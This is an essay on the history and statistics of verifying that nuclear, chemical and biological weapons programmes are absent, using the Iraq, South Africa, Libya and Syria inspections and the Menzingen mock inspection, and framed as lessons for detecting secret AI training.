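# Verifying that a weapons programme does not exist: the historical record and its lessons for detecting secret AI training

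## What has to be shown, and who has tried to show it

In arms control, verification means checking whether a state is keeping a promise about weapons. Much of it deals with things that exist, such as when inspectors count missiles, weigh uranium or watch a crew cut up a bomber. Verification of absence means gathering evidence that a prohibited weapon, programme or activity does not exist in a given place. International inspectors have attempted this in a handful of countries, nearly always for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An international limit on training the most powerful AI systems would also require it, since the limit would mean little if a government or company could train such a system in secret.

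The record is short. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of nuclear inspections in Iraq, South Africa, Libya and North Korea, says that nobody had definitively located a covert nuclear programme until 1991, so nobody had practice in confirming that one was gone. Within about two years, Iraq's programme was discovered after the Gulf War, North Korea's first account of its nuclear material proved inaccurate, and South Africa announced that it had built bombs and dismantled them.

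### Three claims that sound alike

A government that says it has no weapons programme may mean that it never had one, which is true of most countries. Inspectors there can examine the country's ordinary nuclear or chemical industry and look for hidden sites elsewhere, but they have no old weapons factory to tour and no retired bomb designers to interview.

A different claim is that a programme existed and has ended, as South Africa said in 1993 and Libya in 2003. The admission gives inspectors a great deal to work with, but they also need documents showing what happened to every kilogram the factories made and every warhead the engineers filled. A state that burned its papers cannot easily supply those documents.

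Another claim is that a programme that has ended has not restarted. This can become false within months, and the people who did the work the first time still know how. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) gives an idea of the scale of the problem. Demetrius Perricos, the last head of the UN inspectors for Iraq, told the Council that the inspectors had lost track of nearly all of more than 7,900 pieces of dual-use equipment, which has both permitted and prohibited uses.

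Those inspectors, from the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), used "disarmament" for establishing that a programme had ended and "monitoring" for establishing that it had not restarted. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* rates the monitoring a success. Once the monitoring system was running, Iraq dropped missile projects that it had tried to hide in 1992 and 1993, and it returned to forbidden missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were out of the country. Disarmament was less successful because Iraq had destroyed weapons, bulk agents and documents without inspectors present, which made a full accounting impossible. UNMOVIC is assessing its own work here, though senior Iraqis told interviewers that the inspections had deterred them. If the inspectors are right, it was easier to support the claim that Iraq had not restarted its programmes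 than the claim that it had ended them.

### Correct and complete

Checking usually starts from a declaration, a state's own account of its materials, sites and past activities. For example, an imaginary country that has agreed to give up a poison declares two workshops and 100 kilograms of the key ingredient, with 60 still in a storeroom and 40 used in a batch that it later burned. Inspectors weigh the drums and find 60 kilograms. They sample the burn pit, read the logbook and talk to the foreman, and all of this evidence fits a batch of the stated size. The declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true.

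If there is also a third workshop behind a bakery in another town, with 30 kilograms of its own, every line of the declaration is still true, but the declaration is incomplete. Nothing the inspectors did at the two listed workshops could have revealed that.

Inspectors can finish checking whether a declaration is correct, because it gives them a list of items to check. They have no such list when checking whether it is complete, since an undeclared workshop could be behind any bakery or under a school. Finding one is enough to show that the declaration is incomplete. Empty rooms can make completeness more likely but never prove it, and how much each one counts depends on how likely the search was to find a workshop if there had been one.

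Inspectors can detect a discrepancy without finding a secret site. A material balance compares what a state made or imported with what it has on hand, used or destroyed. If a state accounts for 100 kilograms of a material but its foreign supplier's records show sales of 130, the balance is 30 kilograms short. The shortfall is a reason to keep investigating, but it does not settle whether the state is hiding anything, because a burst drum or a clerical error could also explain it.

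Nuclear inspectors apply both tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote civil nuclear energy and prevent its military use, checks nuclear material in states that have signed safeguards agreements with it. The IAEA (2013) told its governing board that, under comprehensive agreements, it has "both the right and the obligation" to verify that states' declarations are correct and complete. For two decades it mostly checked what states had declared. It began a programme to strengthen the check on completeness only in 1993, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

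The wording of the agency's yearly findings now reflects the difference. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that for some states the agency concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and for others that *all* nuclear material did. The agency can draw the stronger finding, called the broader conclusion, only for states that have also brought into force an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. In 2024 the IAEA drew it for 75 of the 137 states that qualified. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives 75 again for 2025, with the evaluation still open for 63 others.

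The IAEA bases even the broader conclusion on finding no indication of undeclared material or activities after evaluating all the information it has. It concedes in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is not possible, and offers "credible assurances" instead.

### The inspectorates and their cases

The IAEA deals only with nuclear matters, so in 1991 the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to cover Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Most of UNSCOM's staff were experts on loan from national governments, and Iraq complained that a few of those governments were using UNSCOM to collect intelligence. Inspections stopped in 1998, and a year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees (UNMOVIC, *Basic facts*, 2002).

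The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, is the permanent inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

Most of the evidence on how attempts to verify absence have gone comes from five cases. Kelley (2023), who worked as an inspector in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, warns in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* against treating any of them as a template because the mandates and conditions were so different.

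| Case | Who inspected | Mandate | Willingness of the state | What the inspectors concluded | What later proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa: nuclear | IAEA, from 1991 | Safeguards agreement, then the state's own invitation | High, though it had already destroyed most weapons records | 1993: declared production fits the findings; no sign of usable weapon parts | Nothing has overturned the finding |
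| Iraq: nuclear, chemical, biological, missiles | IAEA, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, 1991–2003 | Security Council resolutions after a lost war | Concealment at first, uneven later, much better by early 2003 | 2003: no evidence of revived programmes; many older questions open | No significant stockpile, only remnants from before 1991 |
| Libya: nuclear and chemical | IAEA and OPCW, from 2003–04 | Libya's own request and its treaty commitments | High on the nuclear side, with access beyond its legal duties | 2008: nuclear questions no longer outstanding | Nuclear finding has held; in 2011 a new government declared chemical weapons that Gaddafi's had hidden |
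| Syria: chemical | OPCW, from 2013 | OPCW decision and a Security Council resolution | Low under Assad; high since his fall in December 2024 | From 2014: unable to confirm the declaration | 2026: inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions |
| Soviet Union and Russia: biological | British and American teams, 1991–94 | Informal visits, then a three-way statement of 1992 | Low; military laboratories stayed shut | Strong suspicion of an offensive programme; visits lapsed | Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that work had outlived the 1972 ban; no outsider has confirmed that all of it ended |

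Stronger legal powers did not bring better results in these cases. Kerr (2019), in *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States*, notes that Security Council resolutions played no significant role in South Africa or Libya, where the nuclear inspectors finished their work. In Iraq, inspectors could visit any site "at any time and without hindrance", but suspicion remained after the inspections ended. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* attributes the difference to the state's willingness to demonstrate compliance and argues that technical capability was never the limiting factor.

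That is probably right, with two reservations. The Security Council grants sweeping powers where it expects resistance, so strong mandates would tend to coincide with bad outcomes even if the powers helped. A country's willingness to cooperate is also easier to recognise afterwards. UNMOVIC's inspectors listed Libya beside South Africa as a country that had invited inspections and whose declarations had been accepted, but a few years later it emerged that Libya had hidden mustard shells.

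### Missed programmes and false alarms

Inspectors, and the governments that read their reports, can miss a programme that exists. Before 1991, Iraq ran a large nuclear weapons programme that came to light only because of a war. Kerr notes that Iraq was in compliance with its safeguards agreement at the time. Other missed programmes have killed people. Soviet scientists kept making biological weapons after the 1972 ban, and in 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people. In 2017 a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun killed dozens, three years after the last of Syria's declared chemical stockpile had left the country.

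The opposite error is a false alarm, meaning a finding or suspicion of a violation where there is none. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in Iraq and found no evidence of continued or resumed programmes, but the United States led an invasion anyway. Iraq's ambassador later told the Security Council that his country had lost thousands of innocent lives and that its infrastructure had been destroyed, though he blamed Saddam Hussein's government for refusing to cooperate. Suspicion had also helped to keep UN trade sanctions on Iraq for twelve years before the invasion.

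Governments and their intelligence services raised this alarm more than the inspectors did. But UNMOVIC had also reported that many disarmament questions remained open, and a government inclined to suspect the worst could take that as considerable support for its suspicions.

Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. If inspectors treat the invented country's missing 30 kilograms as evidence of a hidden workshop, the country may be punished for a burst drum, but if they write the material off, they may miss a real workshop behind the bakery. Inspectors can also decline to decide either way, as the OPCW did in Syria. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) recounts that from 2014 onwards the OPCW could not confirm that the Assad government's declaration was accurate or complete. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had reason to believe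 there were about 100 more, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In May 2026, with a new government providing access and documents, OPCW inspectors found aerial bombs and rockets at several of them. By August they had verified the destruction of 42 bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

The OPCW was therefore right to withhold confirmation. UNMOVIC did much the same over Iraq's old weapons in 2003, and Iraq had nothing of significance left. Inspectors may have to answer "we cannot confirm it" both when a state is hiding weapons and when it has destroyed them along with the records, and governments still have to act on that answer.

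### "Unending inspections"

UNMOVIC put its *Compendium*, a long history of Iraq's weapons programmes, on its website in June 2007, two days before the Security Council abolished the commission. One chapter gives lessons, which the *Compendium* describes as the inspectors' own views. The fifth key lesson reads, in full: "Proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections."

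Many people at the UN had expected the inspectors' work in Iraq to take about a year. UNMOVIC recalls that after Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industry, defected to Jordan in 1995, inspectors questioned more closely what Iraq gave them, and the burden fell increasingly on Iraq to prove that it had no weapons left. The inspectors call this very difficult for any country and in many cases "a mission impossible". Iraq often said that whatever it did, the inspectors would want more.

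The verdict is open to doubt as a general law. South Africa satisfied its inspectors within about two years, and UNMOVIC cautions that lessons from Iraq may not carry over to other inspections. In the same chapter, UNMOVIC also maintains that nobody could hide an entire forbidden programme from an effective and comprehensive inspection system. The two lessons are hard to reconcile. If thorough inspectors are bound to find at least part of a programme, then years of finding nothing should be strong evidence that none exists, and inspections should be able to end. All five cases bear on when inspections can end and what a state or its inspectors would have to show first.

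The UN inspections in Iraq ended with a Security Council vote in 2007. By then the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led organisation, had searched the occupied country without a hostile government obstructing it. Perricos, the acting head of the UN inspection body UNMOVIC, still told the Council that there was a "residue of uncertainty" and that some questions would have stayed open even after more sampling and interviews. He left it to the Council to decide whether it could accept that uncertainty. Fourteen members did, while Russia abstained, objecting that UNMOVIC had never certified that the Iraq file could be closed.

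## What a search that finds nothing proves

If inspectors had a fair chance of finding a weapons programme and found none, that is evidence that the programme does not exist. The better their chance was, the stronger the evidence. People often say of hidden weapons that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but this is true only when the search could not have found anything.

Suppose 50 out of 100 countries have a secret programme. Inspectors search all 100, detect 80% of the programmes and never raise a false alarm. They find 40 programmes and miss 10, and they also find nothing in the 50 countries without one. Of the 60 countries where they find nothing, 10 have a programme, so for each of those 60 the search has lowered the chance of a programme from 50% to about 17%.

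The same reasoning works for any starting point. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a programme exists, and let d be the detection probability, the chance that inspectors would find the programme if there were one. A search can come up empty because the programme exists and the inspectors missed it, which has probability p(1−d), or because there is no programme, which has probability 1−p. The probability of a programme after an empty search is the first of these as a share of the total:

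p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)]

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

| Probability of a programme before the search | After an empty search with d = 0.2 | After an empty search with d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% |

Two people can therefore agree on how good an empty search was and still disagree about whether the country has a programme, without either making a mistake. After a search with d = 0.8, someone who began at 90% still thinks a programme more likely than not, while someone who began at 10% has almost ruled it out. The search cut both people's odds of a programme to a fifth of what they were.

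An official whom intelligence reports had wrongly convinced that Iraq was almost certainly armed could still be suspicious after the empty searches of 2002 and 2003, but should have been less so. Conetta (2003) made this point in *Disarming Iraq* a few weeks after the invasion, arguing that more than 2,000 inspections since 1991 had found no hidden stores and should have raised confidence that Iraq had not hidden large amounts. It was unreasonable to treat an empty search as a sign of guilt on the grounds that only a guilty state would hide things so well. Searches always find nothing in a country with no programme (false alarms aside), but only sometimes find nothing in a country that has one, so finding nothing can never make a programme more likely.

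Observers may also disagree about d, the probability that a search would find a programme if one existed. For an observer who starts out thinking a programme is 50% likely, finding nothing lowers that probability to 17% after a good search and to 44% after a poor one. Disagreement about d is easier to settle than disagreement about the starting probability, because inspectors can sometimes calculate d or test it.

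### Sampling from a list

The calculation is simplest when inspectors have a complete list of sites and choose at random which to visit. Suppose a country has N sites, r of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit n. Each offending site has a chance of n/N of receiving a visit and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping one. The chance that all r escape is about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself r times, which gives the chance of catching at least one:

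d ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^r

(The exact figure is slightly higher, because inspectors do not visit the same site twice.)

If inspectors visit 100 of 1,000 sites at random, they have a 10% chance of catching a single offending site. If there are ten offending sites, the chance of catching at least one rises to 65%, and about 206 visits would bring it to 90%. Inspectors would need 900 visits to have a 90% chance of catching a single site. Random visits are much better at ruling out a, programme spread over many sites than a compact one. Someone who thought a programme was 50% likely should, after 100 clean visits, lower that estimate to 26% if the programme would be spread over ten sites, but only to 47% if it would occupy one.

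All these figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit a site with one. If they recognise it only half the time, their chance of catching at least one of the ten sites in 100 visits drops from 65% to 40%.

A more serious difficulty is that N counts only the sites on the list, so the formula's result is easily mistaken for a result about the whole country. Sampling the list has no chance of finding an undeclared workshop like the one behind the bakery. Inspectors can only estimate how likely a violator would be to use a listed site. If that chance is one half, a flawless inspection of the entire list has a detection probability of 0.5, and finding nothing lowers an observer's estimate that a programme exists from 50% to 33%. Further visits to the same sites cannot lower it any more.

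### Blind spots that searches share

Repeating a search should help. Two searches are independent if whatever caused the first to miss a programme has no effect on whether the second finds it. Two independent empty searches with d = 0.8 lower an observer's estimate of the probability that a programme exists from 50% to 17% and then to 4%. Three would lower the estimate of the observer who began at 90% to about 7%, so enough independent empty searches will bring observers who began far apart into agreement.

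But searches often fail for the same reason each time. Suppose that a method finds every programme above ground and none below, and that one programme in five is below ground. Its detection probability is 0.8, and the first empty search lowers the observer's estimate of the chance that a programme exists from 50% to 17%, as before. The estimate stays at 17% even after 100 such searches, because any programme the first search missed is underground and the later ones will miss it too.

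Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could check that an object was not a warhead by counting the neutrons it emitted. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues (2023), in *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, point out that neutron counts can reveal plutonium but not a weapon made only with uranium, which emits far fewer neutrons. Counting for longer would not solve this, but a gamma-ray detector, which picks up a different kind of radiation, might.

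A second search method with different weaknesses can be worth more than many repetitions of the first, even if it is less effective on its own. The 2,000 inspections in Iraq that Conetta cited should not count as 2,000 separate pieces of evidence, because many of them relied on the same documents, interviews and defectors' reports, and the inspectors never set out to search the whole country. Conetta also cited American surveillance, which had different blind spots from a team on the ground and had also found no hidden stores.

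### What the IAEA tries to detect

A detection probability means little unless we specify what inspectors must detect and how soon. The same inspection might be almost certain to detect ten missing fuel assemblies but have no chance of detecting a missing gram of nuclear material.

The IAEA sets the amount at one "significant quantity", which is roughly how much nuclear material might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, which is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is at least 20% enriched, and 75 kilograms if it is less enriched.

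Inspectors have to check nuclear material more often if a state could quickly turn it into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state with its workshops ready would need seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

The agency uses these figures to set a two-part goal for each facility. Inspectors should do enough to conclude that nobody removed a significant quantity between one stocktaking and the next, or secretly produced plutonium or other weapon-usable material there. They should also make enough periodic checks to conclude that nobody took such an amount abruptly during the year. For each state, the IAEA can also set a target probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. The targets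 need not be near certainty. The agency's glossary gives a 50% chance of detecting gross defects, such as a dummy in place of a fuel assembly, as an example of how thoroughly inspectors might check fresh fuel.

The IAEA may inspect some facilities less intensively in countries where it has drawn its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. In the terms used above, it can accept a lower d because p is low. This is a sensible use of limited staff if p really is low. But the agency bases the broader conclusion partly on finding no sign of undeclared work, so if its evaluation misses such work, it could also relax its checks at declared plants.

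### A field test at Menzingen

On 8 March 2023, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and several partners held a mock inspection at a former Swiss air-defence base near Menzingen. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes the imagined treaty on which the inspection was based. Russia and the United States would move their non-strategic nuclear weapons, such as bombs for fighter aircraft, from stores near the bases that would use them to central stores further away. Inspectors would then visit the old stores to confirm that no weapons remained. Neither country would have to reveal how many weapons it had or how they worked.

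The base measured about 600 by 400 metres and had 32 hardened bunkers. Six people played inspectors, six played hosts and six observed. The inspectors first walked the site with a diagram from the hosts and found several structures missing from it. One was a bunker just like those marked on the diagram as possible weapon stores. The hosts said it belonged to the launch control system and, following their script, refused to open it. The inspectors photographed and measured the door and recorded a challenge. They also looked into a row of garages that the hosts had classed as unsuitable for weapons, and disagreed with that classification.

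In the two bunkers the inspectors chose to enter, crude methods worked well. One inspector partly lifted a pallet with a container on it and judged it to weigh under 100 kilograms, which suggested no warhead was inside. Another container sounded hollow when the inspectors tapped it.

The radiation measurements took place in four other bunkers, each with one closed container. Two containers held radioactive material and two were empty, and the inspectors did not know which were which.

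| What was in the container | Method | Counts | Alarm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron source | Neutrons | 4,485 | 28 | Correct alarm |
| Nothing | Neutrons | 45 | 28 | False alarm |
| Depleted uranium | Gamma rays | 1,744 above background | 52 | Correct alarm |
| Nothing | Gamma rays | 130 above background, in the range used for plutonium | 146 | Correctly cleared |

Lepowsky and colleagues concluded that the false alarm came from neutrons leaking in from the source in the bunker next door. To set the neutron threshold, the inspectors had measured the natural background just outside the bunker and got 13 counts in 150 seconds. Random counts like these typically vary by about the square root of their average, here 3.6, and the inspectors put the threshold four times that far above the background, at 28. The empty container then gave 45. After the experiment, with the radioactive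 material gone, the same bunker gave 1.5. A background measurement inside the bunker with the container taken away would have included the leak, but the inspectors could not move the container. The fourth container also came close to a false alarm, probably because the inspectors pointed the detector at the wall to measure the background and at the doors to measure the container.

Under the rules of the exercise, the false alarm from an empty box led the inspectors to report that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons at the site, the same conclusion they might have reached if the box had held a real warhead.

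False alarms also make a positive finding weaker evidence of a violation. If p is the prior probability of a violation, d is the probability of detecting one, and a is the probability of an alarm when there is none, the probability that an alarm is genuine is pd / [pd + (1−p)a]. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.8, this is 64% if a is 5% and 31% if a is 20%. One false alarm from two empty containers is too little data to estimate a, but it suggests that the rate in the field could be well above the rate implied by the four-standard-deviation threshold.

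The opposite error is possible too. Lepowsky and colleagues note that a dishonest host could hide a radioactive source nearby during the background measurement, which would raise the threshold and let a real weapon pass.

The exercise also tested whether satellites could detect a host clearing out a site before the inspectors arrived, since the model rules gave the host at least 24 hours' warning. Two of the six commercial satellite companies the organisers approached could provide images for the period they wanted. Cloud obscured the site in the days before the inspection, but a radar image from the evening before showed what may have been a moving vehicle. Older images had already revealed some of the structures missing from the diagram. Podvig argues that gaps in coverage matter less than they seem to, because removing a whole store of weapons takes many vehicles and guards, and the host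 cannot know which satellites are photographing the site.

The Menzingen exercise showed that the procedures can work and revealed where they go wrong. It did not give a detection probability that applies elsewhere, because the team tested two containers with radioactive material in them, neither had any real shielding, and the hosts were following a script. Lepowsky and colleagues add that a state might store its weapons partly disassembled, with the nuclear parts in rooms closed to inspectors, so even fairly small containers might need checking.

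The design also depends on inspectors knowing which sites to visit. Podvig defends this assumption for the imagined treaty because Russia and the United States keep such weapons in guarded stores that are easy to recognise from above and whose locations are well known. Podvig considers it much harder to confirm that a whole country has no nuclear weapons, and says inspectors would need the right to demand entry to virtually any facility. A government starting a secret programme would have good reason to avoid buildings that look like weapon stores.

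### When the violator chooses where to hide

A government chooses a hiding place with the inspectors in mind, but probability formulas like the one for sampling treat the location as random. Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest between government and inspectors. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe them as extending ordinary statistical testing to cases where the other side can manipulate the data.

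Inspectors should choose sites unpredictably. If they never visit schools because schools are unlikely places for a weapons workshop, a violator has a reason to put one in a school. If they instead visit 100 of 1,000 sites at random, each site has a 10% chance of being visited, and the violator gains nothing by studying the inspectors' habits. But the violator can still lower the risk by using fewer sites. Moving the work from ten buildings into one cuts the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them from 65% to 10%. Against a careful violator, it is therefore safer to plan on 10%, unless the work is too big for one building.

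Some sites may also suit a violator better than others. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), inspectors should then concentrate on the sites where a violator gains most from cheating, and should expect most of the cheating there as well. The paper also applies the theory to ticket inspectors on public transport in Munich. In 1997 they collected only about half of what they cost, although they checked about as often as the model recommends and, in the model, fines should have covered the cost. Avenhaus suggests that fines fell short partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away.

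Inspectors can also deter a violation that they are unlikely to catch. Suppose a state would gain g from an undetected violation and lose s, for example through sanctions, from a detected one. In Avenhaus's model, the state will comply if the probability of detection is above g / (g + s). This threshold is 50% when the gain and the loss are equal, 10% when the loss is nine times the gain, and 80% when the gain is four times the loss.

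False alarms raise this threshold because they harm states that comply. If a compliant state loses f from a false alarm, and false alarms happen with probability a, the detection probability must exceed (g + fa) / (g + s). With g and s both at 10, f at 4 and a at 25%, the threshold is 55%, compared with 50% without false alarms.

False alarms also give inspectors a reason not to inspect. If a state is certain to comply, inspecting it can produce only false alarms, so the inspectors would do better not to inspect. But then the state can gain by cheating. Avenhaus shows that compliance becomes stable again if the inspectors credibly commit in advance to inspecting every time, with a test just sensitive enough to make cheating not worthwhile.

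The weak point of these models is their numbers for gain and loss. A fare dodger's gain is the price of a ticket, but nobody can say precisely what a bomb is worth to a government that fears invasion, and the IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The models are still useful for showing that p is not fixed before the inspectors arrive. A government that expects a thorough search may give up its plans, as UNMOVIC believed Iraq had done with some of its missile projects, and the inspectors will then find nothing because the risk of being caught deterred the government.

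## Reconstructing past production: South Africa

By the time inspectors examined South Africa's nuclear programme, the government had built six bombs, removed their uranium cores and melted the cores down. Several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained in storage. The inspectors could weigh it, but they also had to find out whether it was all the country had made. To do this, they reconstructed fifteen years of production at a single factory and compared the result with the amount in storage.

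### A declaration that left out the bombs

South Africa made the uranium for its weapons at the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, usually called the Y-plant. According to the chronology in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the plant delivered its first highly enriched uranium in 1978, and South Africa completed its first nuclear device the following year. All the devices were gun-type weapons, which cause a nuclear explosion by firing one piece of uranium into another. They are simple to design but need a lot of uranium. In February 1990, when President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle the weapons, six were complete and a seventh was unfinished.

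Armscor, the state arms company, took the uranium out of the weapons, melted it and sent it back to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), which ran the Y-plant. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Armscor returned the last of the uranium on the night of 5 September, and the country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on 16 September.

South Africa then sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities, which included the uranium but not the reason for making it. Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC, argued that the omission was legal because the treaty applies only from the day a state joins. Kelley agrees that South Africa had no duty to explain where the uranium came from.

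The IAEA's member states had asked it to check that the list was complete, and its inspectors began work in November 1991. Ten months later, they reported in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) that they had found no evidence that anything was missing. But they had also found an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance of the Y-plant, and another at a larger plant that made reactor fuel.

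The inspectors had come close to the weapons programme without recognising it. Acting on information they had received, they asked to see an air force target range at Vastrap in the Kalahari desert. There they found a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor, which their hosts said was an air force store and workshop. It was almost certainly the corrugated iron shed that, as Stumpf later wrote, South Africa had put up in 1987 over one of the site's two shafts for nuclear tests. The inspectors reported no evidence of nuclear testing at Vastrap, which was correct but incomplete. South Africa had prepared the shafts but abandoned the site without exploding anything there.

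De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993. The inspectors might soon have raised the subject themselves. Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA's team in South Africa, recalled in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that the uranium stock was too large to be just fuel for the country's research reactor. He was relieved that South Africa disclosed the bombs first.

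### Following the uranium-235

An enrichment plant does not create or destroy uranium-235. It divides the uranium that goes in, called the feed, into a product with a higher share of uranium-235 and a waste stream with a lower share, called the tails. The uranium-235 in the feed must therefore equal the uranium-235 in the product plus the uranium-235 in the tails, which means that:

uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the tails

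For example, 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium contain 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235. If the tails contain 4.55 kilograms of it, the other 2.56 kilograms must have gone into the product, which is enough for about 2.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. If the plant's owner declares only 2 kilograms of product, inspectors will want to know where the other roughly 0.8 kilograms went.

The AEC had measured its enriched uranium precisely, but not its tails. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) explains that the share of uranium-235 in the tails varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the plant's life. Staff filled each storage cylinder in five or six layers, so a sample from the top might be quite different from the uranium at the bottom. Cochran counts some 600 cylinders and Stumpf more than 270, but they agree that nobody had analysed the contents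 accurately. The AEC told inspectors that it had taken little trouble over the tails because depleted uranium was worth so little.

The AEC estimated that the tails contained 0.456% uranium-235 on average. The standard deviation, a measure of the likely error, was 0.071 percentage points, or 15.6% of the estimate. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, also learned from unnamed sources that the plant had produced 370,643 kilograms of tails. He used these figures to estimate how much weapons material South Africa had made.

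The natural uranium that ended up as tails had originally contained about 2,635 kilograms of uranium-235. The tails still held about 1,690 kilograms, so roughly 945 kilograms had gone elsewhere. Some had gone into filling the plant each time it started up, and some into reactor fuel. After allowing for both, Cochran estimated that the highly enriched uranium for weapons contained 758 kilograms of uranium-235.

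A 15.6% error in the 1,690 kilograms is about 263 kilograms. Because the product is whatever remains after subtracting the tails, overestimating the tails by 263 kilograms makes the estimate of the product 263 kilograms too low. An error of 15.6% in the tails has thus become an error of 35% in the weapons material. Two standard deviations, the usual margin for 95% confidence, come to 526 kilograms. (The abstract of Cochran's paper gives 256 kilograms instead, but the paper's own calculation yields 526, and 256 is closer to one standard deviation.)

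Cochran assumes that each South African device needed as much as 60 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium, which contains 54 kilograms of uranium-235. The margin of 526 kilograms is therefore enough for nearly ten devices, more than South Africa built.

| True average share of uranium-235 in the tails | Uranium-235 in the weapons material | Enough for about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.314% (two standard deviations low) | 1,284 kg | 24 devices |
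| 0.385% | 1,021 kg | 19 devices |
| 0.456% (the AEC's estimate) | 758 kg | 14 devices |
| 0.527% | 495 kg | 9 devices |
| 0.598% (two standard deviations high) | 232 kg | 4 devices |

South Africa had to account for the gap between its declared stock of highly enriched uranium and the larger total calculated from the balance. It did not have to account for 14 bombs, because the declared stock also included most of the uranium beyond what its six devices needed. The AEC did not publish the gap but said that 526 kilograms was over five times as large. Cochran inferred a gap of 88 to 105 kilograms, enough for about two devices, though he allowed that it could be smaller.

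The gap was well within the margin of error, but this was only weak evidence that South Africa had hidden nothing. Suppose inspectors set their threshold so that an honest state has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 263 kilograms. They would then have only a 7% or 8% chance of detecting one hidden device's worth of uranium, and about a 66% chance of detecting ten devices' worth. The AEC expected better measurements to show that the missing uranium-235 was in the enrichment tails. Cochran pointed out that better measurements could just as easily widen the gap.

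### Fifteen years of logbooks

The inspectors needed evidence about production that did not depend on the tails. South Africa first offered them the Y-plant's operating records. The inspectors considered these insufficient, and the AEC agreed to add accounting records for both enrichment plants, a history of imports and its own past figures for missing material. It also provided figures for the Y-plant's electricity consumption from 1980 onwards. Safeguards agreements require states to keep such records for only five years, but "fortunately", as the IAEA put it, nobody had destroyed these, and many went back to the mid-1970s.

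With these records, inspectors could estimate how much highly enriched uranium the Y-plant could have made. The logs recorded which parts of the plant were working, what staff fed in and drew off, and when production was interrupted. For example, after an accident in August 1979 the plant delivered no highly enriched uranium until July 1981, and for about half of 1986 it made reactor fuel. Every month of lost production lowers the maximum that the plant could have made. If that maximum is close to the declared amount, the plant could have made little extra for a secret stock. One inspector told PNNL that the team had to recreate fifteen years of operations with hand calculators.

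Both the capacity estimate and the uranium balance depended on the AEC's logbooks being genuine. South Africa would not let the originals leave the country, but it let inspectors take small samples from them. The FBI and agencies in other countries dated the paper and ink, and all their results were consistent with the dates in the records. The inspector who did the calculations had never doubted the logs, having come to recognise the quirks of the people who wrote them.

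South Africa could also have exceeded the estimated maximum by feeding the plant with partly enriched uranium. It had bought low-enriched uranium abroad in 1981, and it refused to name the supplier or show the shipping papers. The inspectors analysed samples and found no evidence that any of this uranium had gone into the enrichment plants.

Members of the team made four more visits after their 1992 report. They re-examined particular periods of operation and shutdown, and studied technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's mixture of gases and construction materials. In September 1993 the IAEA announced that the discrepancy at the Y-plant had shrunk substantially. The agency now found it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium-235 in the plant's output matched the feed, and that the declared weapons material matched what the plant could have produced.

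The second of these findings seems to me the stronger, because errors in the tails hardly affect it.

Outsiders cannot check it, however, because the IAEA published neither the size of the original discrepancy nor how much of it remained. Cochran, who wrote without access to the logbooks, still wanted someone to take up South Africa's offer of a more accurate measurement of the tails.

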